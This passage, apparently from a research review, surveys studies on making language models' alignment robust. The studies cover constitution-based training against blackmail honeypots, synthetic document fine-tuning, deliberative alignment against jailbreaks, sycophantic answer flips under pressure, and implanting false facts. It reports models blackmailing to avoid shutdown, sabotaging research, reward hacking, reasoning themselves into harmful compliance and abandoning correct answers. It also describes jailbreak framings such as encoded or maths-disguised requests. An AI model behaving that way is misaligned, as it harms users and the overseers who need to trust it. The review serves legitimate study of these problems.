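The last row comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one step of a process to measure its effect. Without the final rewrite, the advice data produced almost no improvement. The first drafts were already about ethical dilemmas, and Claude had written them under instructions to follow the constitution, so neither the subject matter nor those instructions can explain much of the improvement.

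Training on advice also helped on a broader set of tests, an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while training on scenarios like the honeypots had not reduced misalignment. Anthropic saw the same pattern in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. Haiku 4.5 was also trained on scenarios like the honeypots, so its perfect score on blackmail is weak evidence that teaching reasons works.

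### What a model falls back on

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to find out why the models misbehaved. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools and took no actions by itself. The researchers suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, treating the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and continuing as an AI in science fiction might.

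In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. Safety training seems to have shaped a character called Claude more than it shaped the model's behaviour in general. But the model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name can explain only part of the problem.

If bad expectations from pretraining cause the misbehaviour, better ones should help. The researchers tested this with synthetic document fine-tuning, further training on machine-written texts that present something as part of the world. They began with 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI acts in line with the constitution. None targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, but misbehaviour fell significantly. A much larger collection added blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about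 the constitution. With that collection and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

Stories can also teach reasons, because they can explain why a character acts a certain way. About 12,000 stories showed an AI with good "mental health", for example one that stays calm in difficult conversations and sets boundaries. Adding these to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind and ethical AI would have worked as well.

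OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* raises a more basic doubt. It compares three versions of a model similar to o4-mini. One was trained on 340 million tokens of documents about AIs that behave well, another on the same amount about AIs that behave badly, and the third on neither. All three then received reasoning training but no safety training. Their average scores in realistic tests of the models as agents did not differ significantly. In a blackmail scenario, the model trained on documents about good AIs did better than the one trained on documents about bad AIs, but both did substantially better than the model trained on neither.

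OpenAI suggests that such documents may help by making alignment more salient, whatever the AIs in them do. Kutasov and colleagues compared their first stories only with no stories, so they can't rule out this explanation. But OpenAI's experiment was not a replication, because its documents did not explain a constitution and its models lacked the safety training that Claude received. It reused documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which is more favourable to the idea that models fall back on pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier evidence that models resist further training and revert to tendencies they learned in pretraining.

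The model trained on the constitution also gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think". This difference remained after the researchers added high-quality examples of answers in line with the constitution, and it was present even in Opus 4.5. Versions that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less, so the model had not simply memorised the text. But it seems to have learned Claude's values partly as facts about a character it did not fully identify with, which would also explain why changing the name had such a large effect.

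### Whether the effect lasts

Anthropic's models go through a lot of reinforcement learning after this kind of training, which could undo it. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-class model, three of them trained on constitution documents, and gave all four the same reinforcement learning. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to behave better throughout. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it pushed the models in the direction they were already going.

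Unrelated or opposing training is a harder test. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested model spec midtraining this way. This closely related method trains a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it on example answers. They took two versions of Qwen3-32B, one trained on both documents and examples and one on examples alone, and trained both further on harmless, unrelated material. At its worst point, the version without documents had lost 88% of its improvement on honeypot scenarios, and the version with documents had lost 39%. These figures come from one run each, but the difference is large.

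*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reproduced the method and then replaced some of the good examples with examples of the opposite behaviour. The misalignment score rose from 0.06 with no bad examples to 0.31 with 2% and 0.67 with 20%. Models trained on the documents still did better at every level than models that were not, but a small amount of contrary training overcame much of the protection the documents gave.

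A model can also state and defend a belief that has little influence on how it learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a test instead of doing the task) as an acceptable way to help developers find those flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. But once reinforcement learning had taught the model to hack, it became more misaligned overall than models that had never read the documents. Earlier research had found that models that learn to reward hack often begin to misbehave in other ways too, and a model that regarded hacking as harmless might have been expected to avoid this.

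Jose and Stastny think documents can create new associations more easily than override old ones. If so, constitution documents should be good at teaching a model what Claude values but less reliable at displacing what the model has already learned about how AIs behave.

### Reasons or better answers

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions, but their ablation does not isolate the effect of the reasons. It shows that having Claude rewrite its advice with reference to the constitution was essential. However, Claude could change anything in the answer, including the recommendation, the tone and the amount of detail. To isolate the reasons, the researchers would have needed answers of equal quality and length that contained no explanation.

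Training on reasons also changes what a model writes when it faces the dilemma. In the blackmail scenario, one model trained on advice considered five options, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and then accepted the shutdown. The training may therefore have worked by getting the model to reason on the spot, in which case the disposition itself could be no stronger than before.

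de la Fuente and Conmy came closer to isolating the reasons, with much smaller models and simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B to put its final answers to maths questions in a box, then checked whether it did the same for other questions. It boxed 10.3% of answers after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each example began with a sentence saying that it always boxes its final answer. A neutral sentence about the question being one of a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, which they can't explain. Other filler sentences gave lower figures, down to 21.5%. The content of the "reason" clearly helped, but so did adding almost any sentence. Besides, a sentence that states a rule does not explain why anyone should follow it.

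Two further experiments used fuller explanations to teach a small model either concern for animals or a wish to keep running. Explicit reasons for the behaviour strengthened it more than ordinary practical reasons did. The behaviour was also stronger when GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons than when the small model wrote its own. This fits poorly with the human theory, in which elaboration means a person's own thinking, although GPT-4.1 may have written better explanations. Most of the test measured whether the behaviour spread to new situations, and only a few prompts challenged it.

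Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made a more direct comparison using three constitutions with the same five rules for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The first gave no reasons, the second said the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of the rules from the fifth, which was to favour America. The third constitution's reason for avoiding harm, for instance, was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. The researchers trained models on these constitutions, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking one of the rules.

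The reasons made little difference. All three models learned to give harmful answers at about the same rate, and were about equally likely to argue that their rule against harm did not cover the request. This result counts against the idea that any justification will strengthen a rule, but it is weaker evidence against *Teaching Claude Why* than it appears. The American rationale was contrived, and each constitution had only one training run. All three models had also trained on answers written under instructions to consider the constitution, so even the model with bare rules had seen examples of how to apply them. Kutasov and colleagues mostly varied that kind of case-by-case reasoning. Khursheed and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Li and others, in which explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules to excuse breaking them.

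Teaching reasons may not be necessary. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual reinforcement learning with training that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution in difficult conversations. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests that were separate from its training. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement on a representative set of tests, so exposure to difficult conversations was not enough.

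The improvement also persisted under hostile instructions. When the models were told to act as bad medical advisers, the ordinary model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trained model's fell only from 0.455 to about 0.336. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good conduct across varied situations and did not set out to teach reasons, although one of the traits they rewarded, transparency about the model's own thinking, may have encouraged it to explain itself. Their experiment shows that rewarding conduct in this way can produce much of the wider improvement that Anthropic attributes to teaching principles.

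Nobody outside Anthropic has repeated the main advice experiment on a large model. Kutasov and colleagues warn that details of Anthropic's training may affect the results in ways they have not documented, and that other models may respond differently.

### Reason-based training against jailbreaks

The honeypots contain no jailbreaks, but *Refuse without Refusal* also tested its three groups of models on four benchmarks of jailbreak-style and other harmful requests. One group was trained on bare refusals, one on reasons alone and one on both. One of the benchmarks, WildJailbreak, consists of adversarial prompts modelled on those that real users write. The table shows how often the models complied, so lower is better.

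| Model | Test | Bare refusals | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of four benchmarks | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildJailbreak | 24% | 17% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | Average of four benchmarks | 27% | 15% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | WildJailbreak | 33% | 16% | 16% |

Training on reasons helped both models resist jailbreaks, especially Mistral. The Mistral model trained on reasons alone also answered 76% of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 55% for the one trained on bare refusals, so the gain did not come from general suspicion. The advantage was less clear without an attack. On one set of plain harmful requests, the models trained on reasons alone complied 6% of the time, and those trained on bare refusals only 1% or 2%. A developer who tested only plain requests might therefore have chosen the models that were easier to jailbreak.

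This is the best evidence that reasons in the training data protect against jailbreaks, but it comes from models trained on only 256 safety examples each. Some of the benefit may come from the explanations being longer and more varied rather than from the reasons themselves.

In a second, weaker test, Khursheed and colleagues disguised harmful requests as maths problems. Before any training that rewarded rule-breaking, the original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests, and the models trained on constitutions did so less often. Including reasons in the constitution again made little difference, but with so few harmful answers to begin with, a real benefit would have been hard to detect.

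## Reasoning while under challenge

Training on reasons happens long before anyone challenges the model. Many current models also reason when challenged, because developers have trained them to write a chain of thought, which is working that comes before the final answer and that users often can't see. A model could use it to spot a trick or recheck an answer the user disputes. Researchers can switch this reasoning off in many models, so they can test its effect separately from that of earlier training.

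### Recalling a policy before answering

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way of training models to reason about safety rules before they answer. OpenAI thought earlier models gave in to jailbreaks partly because they had to respond instantly and had to infer the rules from many labelled examples without reading the rules themselves.

The training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but has had no safety training. The developers put the relevant part of OpenAI's safety policy in the system prompt, and the model reasons through requests and answers them, so nobody has to write example answers by hand. A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out poor results. The developers then delete the policy from the remaining examples and fine-tune the model on them, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy unprompted. Finally,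 reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit the policy.

In one published example, a user sent OpenAI's o1 model an encoded request for help evading the police. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on illegal activity and concluded that it should refuse. OpenAI reported that o1 beat GPT-4o and other leading models both at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless requests that look harmful, so the gain didn't come just from refusing more often. But the comparison can't show whether learning the policy or learning to reason about it helped, because the training method teaches both together and o1 differed from those models in many other ways.

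Later results were less impressive. The philosopher Raphaël Millière notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that the most effective techniques in a standard jailbreak benchmark still succeeded against o1 28% of the time. On a public platform where volunteers try to break models, attacks succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o.

In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) used a version of the method in which small models learn from the reasoning of other, mostly larger, models. The small models picked up the reasoning but kept some of their old unsafe behaviour. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each harmful request, many requests that had first drawn an unsafe answer drew safe ones more than half the time. The unsafe answers also left the network in a state closer to the original model's. Attack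 success fell by about 28% to 35% on three benchmarks when the researchers chose the answer least like the original model's. The training seems to have added a new disposition without removing the old one, much as Jose and Stastny suspected happens with training on documents.

Unlike the results above, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) isolates the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in four open models of moderate size. Between 70% and 97% of requests got the same outcome either way. Where reasoning changed the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more compliant in general, and the fourth became more inclined to refuse.

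The models seemed to decide very early whether to refuse. A simple classifier could predict the decision fairly accurately from the network's internal state at the first token of the chain of thought. When Ri and colleagues held the first fifth of the chain of thought constant, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Some chains of thought swung between leaning towards refusal and towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no detectable effect on the answer.

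Putting a safety reminder at the start of the chain of thought had a larger effect. In Olmo-3-7B-Think, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 71% to 31% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 21% to 49%. By the signal detection formula, Olmo's d′ rose from about 0.26 to 0.53, so the model became somewhat better at telling the two kinds of request apart, although Ri and colleagues describe the result as a trade of one error for the other. The same reminder made Phi-4-Reasoning refuse 72% of harmless requests and only 68% of harmful ones. The experiments did not cover very large models or multi-turn conversations.

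### Eight challenges in a row

A disputed factual answer differs from a refusal because thinking again can show who is right. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine recent models 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model's first answer was correct, it then faced eight challenges in random order, none of which offered any evidence. The user asked if the model was sure, told it to think again, suggested a particular wrong answer, complained of feeling misled, insulted the model, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, and pretended that the two of them had already agreed on a wrong answer.

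The comparison model was GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't write a chain of thought. The last column of the table gives the share of correctly answered questions on which the model changed to a wrong answer at least once.

| Model | First answers correct | Average accuracy under challenge | Questions with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83% | 98.9% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89% | 98.5% | 5% |
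| Grok-3 | 85% | 97.7% | 7% |
| Grok-4.1 | 92% | 97.1% | 14% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91% | 96.5% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82% | 96.3% | 13% |
| Qwen-3 | 90% | 95.0% | 20% |
| GPT-4o (comparison) | 78% | 91.3% | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92% | 89.9% | 40% |
| Claude 4.5 | 95% | 86.3% | 52% |

On a consistency score that penalises early failures more heavily, eight of the nine models did significantly better than GPT-4o, by small to moderate margins. Claude 4.5 was the exception. It gave the most correct first answers but abandoned over half of them at least once. Most flips were temporary, and in every model the most common pattern was to stay wrong for two or more rounds and then return to the right answer.

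Li and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds: self-doubt, social conformity, adopting a suggested answer, emotional susceptibility and "reasoning fatigue". The first four labels mostly depend on which challenge the model faced. For example, giving way after "Are you sure?" counts as self-doubt. Self-doubt and social conformity account for half of all failures, but five of the eight challenges lead to those two labels, so their share is weak evidence about why models give way. The differences between challenges are more informative. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while a claim of expertise was usually the least effective. Claude 4.5 was especially vulnerable to being told that most people disagreed.

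The study is weak evidence that reasoning caused the greater consistency. GPT-4o is older and answered fewer questions correctly before being challenged, and the study didn't test any model both with and without reasoning. GPT-5.1, one of the most consistent models, may not have been reasoning at all. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* documentation lists "none" as the default reasoning setting, and Li and colleagues report using default sampling settings without mentioning a reasoning level.

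The same doubt affects Li and colleagues' result on confidence. They measured how well a model's confidence separated its correct answers from its wrong ones, using AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Confidence averaged 93.5% and varied little. They suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident whether or not its answer is right.

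They did not test that explanation, for instance by varying the length of the justification. The confidence figures also appear to come only from GPT-5.1, the model that may not have been reasoning. The measure also inflates confidence, because it is the geometric mean of the probabilities of five tokens, the four in "The correct answer:" and the chosen letter. If the model is certain of the first four, a score of 93.5% means that it gave the letter a probability of only about 71%. High scores are therefore poor evidence of overconfidence. The averaging would not explain the low AUC, however, because it would leave the answers in the same order of confidence.

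### The same model with reasoning on and off

In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, a follow-up to their earlier study, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) added the missing control by putting Qwen3-32B through eight challenges with its reasoning on and then off. On the original questions, the model changed its answer 12.0% of the time with reasoning and 30.1% without. On a harder set, the figures were 17.5% and 37.1%. Because the model and questions were the same in both conditions, this is much better evidence that reasoning during a challenge protects a correct answer.

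In about half of the remaining flips, the chain of thought still reached the right answer, but the model then gave a wrong one. In one case, a user asked only "Are you sure?" about a question on the location of tonsil tissue. The model reasoned back to option C, its original and correct answer, and then answered D. With reasoning off, only 11% to 15% of flips included working that supported the right answer.

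Combined, these figures show that on the original questions, reasoning reduced flips in which the working also failed to reach the right answer from about 26% of questions to 6%. Flips despite correct working rose slightly, from about 4% to 6%. Li and colleagues tried to prevent such flips by making the model's answer match its chain of thought, but this did more harm than good. Under pressure, the chain of thought discusses the challenger's answer as well as the correct one, so a model that rereads it can pick up the wrong answer.

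Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, help explain why models resist pressure better when they reason. They tested eight newer models with reasoning off, pushing each towards a particular answer for three turns. The models gave up easily checked facts in only 1.3% of conversations. They gave way in 6.4% of conversations on logic puzzles where a single clue refuted the user's answer, and in 29.7% where refuting it took many clues. Fallacies and emotional appeals worked no better than plain repetition.

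Most concessions on the hard puzzles came from models that could not solve them. Models gave way in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they could not reliably solve, but in only 3.5% about puzzles they could. Yang and colleagues then ran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning, and concessions on the hard puzzles fell to zero, from 19.2% for Sonnet and 12.5% for Luna. Reasoning let these models find the answers, and models rarely concede on puzzles they can solve, so the drop can be explained without assuming that reasoning also made them more stubborn.

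Reasoning helps less when the model doesn't check the right thing. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) compared four models with reasoning on and off as they judged sources. No model got better in either mode at telling sources with impossible statistics from sources with valid ones. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text and found no reliable link between the length of a model's chain of thought and whether it gave way.

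### What answers that hold have in common

An elaboration theorist would expect a model that justifies its answer more fully to keep that answer more often. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) reports relevant data from seven models with their reasoning modes off. Each model first wrote an argument for a wrong answer. It then answered the question in a fresh conversation, and if it was right, the researchers showed it the argument without any user claiming to disagree. The flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama had refused to write the argument most often, so a model's reluctance to argue for a wrong answer did not predict its resistance to such an argument.

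Replies averaged about 1,800 characters when a model kept its answer and 1,150 when it flipped. Elaborating may help a model keep its answer, but the extra length may only be a consequence of keeping it. A model that holds firm has to explain what is wrong with the argument, while one that gives way can simply agree. The more stable models may also write longer replies in general. Nikeghbal and colleagues treat the difference as a correlation.

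The first answers were written before any challenge, so they avoid the problem of which came first. They show the opposite pattern, since answers that later flipped were longer and more hedged than answers that held. Models may write more when a question is hard or they are unsure, so length may reflect difficulty rather than thorough thought. The models also flipped more often when told that they had written the wrong argument themselves, by 7 percentage points on average and by nearly 19 in one small model. Reasoning that a model takes to be its own can therefore weaken a correct answer as well as support it.

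Flip rates also varied by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. This fits the finding that models resist challenges best when they can check the answer. Moral judgements can't be checked in this way, so it is unclear how much reasoning can help models resist challenges to them.

### Conflicts between norms

Millière argues that models do not reason about norms. Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and these norms can conflict. For example, a user may ask for dangerous information and give a worthy purpose, such as preparing a lesson. This framing makes helpfulness more prominent and harm less so, and the model follows whichever disposition the wording activates more strongly. On this view, many jailbreaks succeed by exploiting conflicts between the norms a model was trained on.

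People face such conflicts too, and philosophers have a standard account of how to resolve them. W. D. Ross distinguished duties that carry some weight from what a person ought to do after considering everything. Someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise if that is the only way to prevent a serious accident. According to Millière, the ability to stop and weigh duties this way makes people much harder to manipulate than models.

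He accepts that people often fail to use it. Con artists exploit the conflict between helping a colleague and protecting information when they phone an office and claim to need urgent access to a system. They succeed most easily when the employee is hurried, stressed or distracted. An employee with time to think can ask what might go wrong, or whether there is a safer way to help. Training also makes people better at noticing such conflicts.

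One objection is that models miss how implausible an attacker's story is. Millière replies that the same models can recognise an implausible story when asked directly, and that some successful attacks use plausible ones. He also tested DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, and found that it could mention a safety concern in its chain of thought and then comply anyway. In another case it refused in its final answer, but its chain of thought had already set out the dangerous information. He concludes that real deliberation requires a model to notice the conflict, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, weigh them, and act on the result.

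The later experiments support part of this argument. Ri and colleagues found that reasoning rarely changed a decision to refuse and did not improve refusals overall, which is what Millière would expect if models don't use it to weigh norms. Qwen3-32B reasoned correctly but then gave a wrong answer, which clearly fails his last requirement. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) also reports that leading models still fell short when they had to satisfy safety rules and rules about behaviour at the same time.

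The experiments on disputed answers leave open whether models can resolve a conflict between norms when they know all the relevant facts. The results appear to count against him, because reasoning greatly reduced sycophancy, which he classes as a conflict in which helpfulness overrides honesty. But Yang and colleagues found that most concessions on hard puzzles occurred when the model couldn't solve the puzzle, so its main problem was ignorance. Reasoning that supplies the missing answer removes the conflict without the model having to weigh the two norms.

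o1 is a better counterexample, since it improved on both jailbreaks and harmless requests after learning to reason about a written policy. Millière calls the method promising, but says that o1's remaining failures show that it has not solved the problem. His own tests of DeepSeek-R1 are a handful of successful attacks, which prove that the weakness exists but not how common it is. Nor does he cite any experiment that puts people and models under comparable attacks. His claim that people resist better is plausible, but some of the difference may come from opportunity, because an attacker can try thousands of variations on a model and few people would sit through that many attempts.

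### Reasoning that helps a model give way

Thinking carefully does not always protect people either. In the pen experiment, a good mood swayed even the people who read closely, by making their thoughts more favourable. Someone already inclined to give way can use careful thinking to find reasons for doing so, and a more capable thinker will find more convincing ones.

Models produce similar excuses. In an example from Li and colleagues, Grok-4.1 correctly answered that the skin is the body's largest organ. When the user suggested the liver, the model switched, explaining that the liver would be the largest if the question were about internal organs. The model had invented this restriction, which made the user's answer right.

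Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, found that reasoning generally reduced sycophancy in final answers across a range of models, but in some cases hid it behind calculation errors, faulty logic or one-sided arguments. In the three open models they examined internally, the tendency to agree with the user changed as the reasoning went on. In the refusals that Ri and colleagues studied, by contrast, the outcome was largely settled at the start, and much of the later reasoning did not affect it.

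A model can reason its way into complying with a harmful request even when nobody is trying to manipulate it. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that sometimes did this after further training in reasoning on harmless material, partly by concluding that a plainly harmful request was less harmful than it was. A small amount of training in reasoning about safety largely stopped this and left their general reasoning ability intact.

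## Facts implanted in a model and then disputed

Embeddedness is hard to study in a refusal because nobody can list everything in a model that the refusal is connected to. A false fact is easier to study, since researchers can describe a world in which it is true, train a model on texts from that world, and then argue with the model about it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this with 24 false facts in *Believe It or Not*. Their experiments are the clearest test so far of whether a belief with more support is harder to dislodge.

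Belief depth is how closely an implanted fact behaves like knowledge the model gained in pretraining. It has three measures. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks only indirectly related to it. Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when it examines its own answer or someone disputes it. Internal representation is whether the network processes the fact as it processes true statements. Robustness corresponds to what psychologists call resistance, and generality is the closest of the three to embeddedness.

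### Implanting a fact

The facts came in four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the model's training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in August 2022 |
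| Event after the training data ends | 5 | President Trump abandoned his April 2025 tariffs within days |

Each fact had a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true. One false fact was that stock traders are unconsciously drawn to prices that match Fibonacci ratios. Its context included an invented discoverer, an analysis of 14 million trades, brain scans and a hedge fund that had profited from the idea. Implanting a fact therefore also implanted a set of beliefs that supported it.

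Slocum and colleagues compared three ways of implanting the facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B and one fact at a time. The simplest was a system prompt, chosen for each fact as the most effective of 20 persuasive versions written by Claude. Another was AlphaEdit, which directly changes a few of the network's weights so that a subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, leads to a new answer.

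The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model read the universe context and listed kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposed specific documents of each kind, wrote them, and criticised and revised each draft. This produced 40,000 documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens.

The researchers mixed these synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model to predict the next token, as in pretraining. Each synthetic document began with a short marker that the model received as input but was not trained to produce. The marker and the web texts made the model less likely to mention the fact in unrelated conversations. Anthropic uses the same general method to train Claude on documents about its constitution.

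### Applying the fact

One of the egregious facts was that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C), with frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract. To test generality, the researchers asked models to write code for a smart oven, discuss safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget question doesn't mention baking temperatures, but running ovens hotter affects how long they last, so a model that treated the fact as true should give a different estimate.

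Across the 24 facts, models usually applied what they had learned from either the documents or the system prompt. In practical tasks such as writing code, they did so less often with egregious facts. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often implanting one part of a story without the rest. This is unsurprising because it was designed to change single associations, such as a country's capital.

### Arguing with the model

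The researchers then challenged the beliefs. In one test, they told the model in a system prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was false in a passage supporting the implanted fact. In a third, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the fact for four turns, pointing out contradictions. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false version, and the researchers discarded ambiguous answers.

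Models that had the fact only in their system prompt often gave it up, and the edited models did badly too. Models trained on documents mostly kept the fact, and the instruction to distrust their training had only a slight effect on them.

In Kansas, 59% of voters rejected the amendment, but in the implanted version it passed by 52% to 48%. When both models were told to distrust their recent training, the model with the system prompt gave the real outcome, while the model trained on documents repeated the false outcome in detail. In the debate, the document-trained model defended its account to the end, citing high turnout in rural counties. The prompted model eventually admitted its story had problems but never clearly said the amendment had failed.

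That debate was not a very demanding test, though, because in the published transcripts the opponent mostly argues that such a narrow win couldn't have had such immediate legal effects, and never gives the real result. A simulated web search that returned the true account worked much better, substantially reducing belief in the implanted facts. But a search result supporting a false fact swayed the original, untrained model about as much, so here too the implanted facts behaved like genuine knowledge.

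More reasoning made little difference to the beliefs. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B on six of the facts and had it reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering. They tried setting a number of reasoning steps, asking for more rigorous analysis, telling it to imagine thinking for between five seconds and a working day, and forcing an exact length, but none of these consistently weakened the beliefs. With the baking fact, the model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

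The model changed sides during its reasoning in 10% of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth if the implanted claim was egregiously false, and towards the falsehood if the claim was more plausible. Ri and colleagues similarly found that the start of the chain of thought largely determined whether a model refused. Slocum and colleagues suggest that current training gives models little reason to question their own beliefs.

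A model could also pass these tests by pretending to believe the fact. To check this, the researchers told a model without this training to pretend that each fact was true. It gave the false answer to plain questions but abandoned the false claim much more when told to scrutinise its reasoning. The researchers also wrote scenarios in which the false answer would cause real harm. In these scenarios, the document-trained models gave the false answer far more often than the pretending model on subtle facts and events before the training cutoff, so simple role-play is unlikely to explain their answers on those facts.

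The egregious falsehoods held up less well. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. Neither document training nor a system prompt made models reliably choose the egregious falsehood when they read the true and false accounts side by side.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, adapted several of these tests for the smaller Qwen3-8B. They trained 25 models, each on documents about one false fact, and trained another to accept any fact placed in a special part of its prompt. In the tests of indirect reasoning, the model trained to use the special prompt did nearly as well as the single-fact models, except on events after the training cutoff. The difference was larger when a user asked if the model was sure and then said that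 authoritative sources disagreed, with the single-fact models keeping their answers more often.

In both studies, a model could apply a fact widely and still abandon it under pressure, which makes generality a questionable measure of embeddedness. A fact in a prompt can influence many answers while the model's original knowledge stays intact in the weights, where the model can still draw on it when someone challenges the fact.

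### What linear probes detect

Researchers can also look for signs of belief inside the network. At each layer, the network represents text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned coefficient and adds the results. To estimate whether a statement is true, it calculates:

p(true) = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of coefficients and *b* is a constant. σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The probe learns its coefficients from statements already labelled true or false. If it also works on new subjects, the activations must contain information that correlates with truth, although the model may not use that information the way the probe does.

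Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on 200 simple statements that put a subject in the right or wrong category, such as classing an airline as a company or a plant. They then applied the probe to the implanted facts and counted a success only when it labelled the false version true and the true version false. System prompts and documents both usually succeeded, except with the most egregious facts.

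But the prompted models often gave up those same beliefs when challenged, so passing this probe doesn't mean a belief will last. Sutradhar and Roger found a similar mismatch with another method, the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a network's activations point towards. Words such as "false" and "wrong" rarely surfaced when their model with the special prompt processed a false fact, yet that model gave up its beliefs more easily than models trained on single facts.

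A stricter experiment tested whether any linear probe could distinguish implanted falsehoods from truths. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the falsehoods implanted through documents, but missed all the events after the training cutoff and three of the five before it.

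A probe might detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe seems to have relied partly on signs of what was normal or unusual. It also responded to features associated with hypothetical scenarios, which suggests disbelief more strongly. The probe result is therefore some evidence that the model doesn't fully believe egregious facts, but the behavioural tests are better evidence.

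*What happens when you train models on false facts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used probes to test whether an implanted belief spreads to related ones. It trained 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models on the baking fact and two others. The probe's coefficients were the average activations for true statements minus the average for false ones. The table gives the probe's probability of truth before and after training for the implanted claim and for 20 related statements that the claim should have made more likely.

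| Implanted claim | Model size | Claim itself | Related statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cakes need unusual baking methods | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| Mathematical results depend on location | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |
| Astronomers found a new dwarf planet in 2024 | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |

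In the larger model, only the claim about mathematics clearly raised the related statements. The baking claim itself rose sharply, but the statements that follow from it did not. This suggests that training can implant a fact without connecting it to much else.

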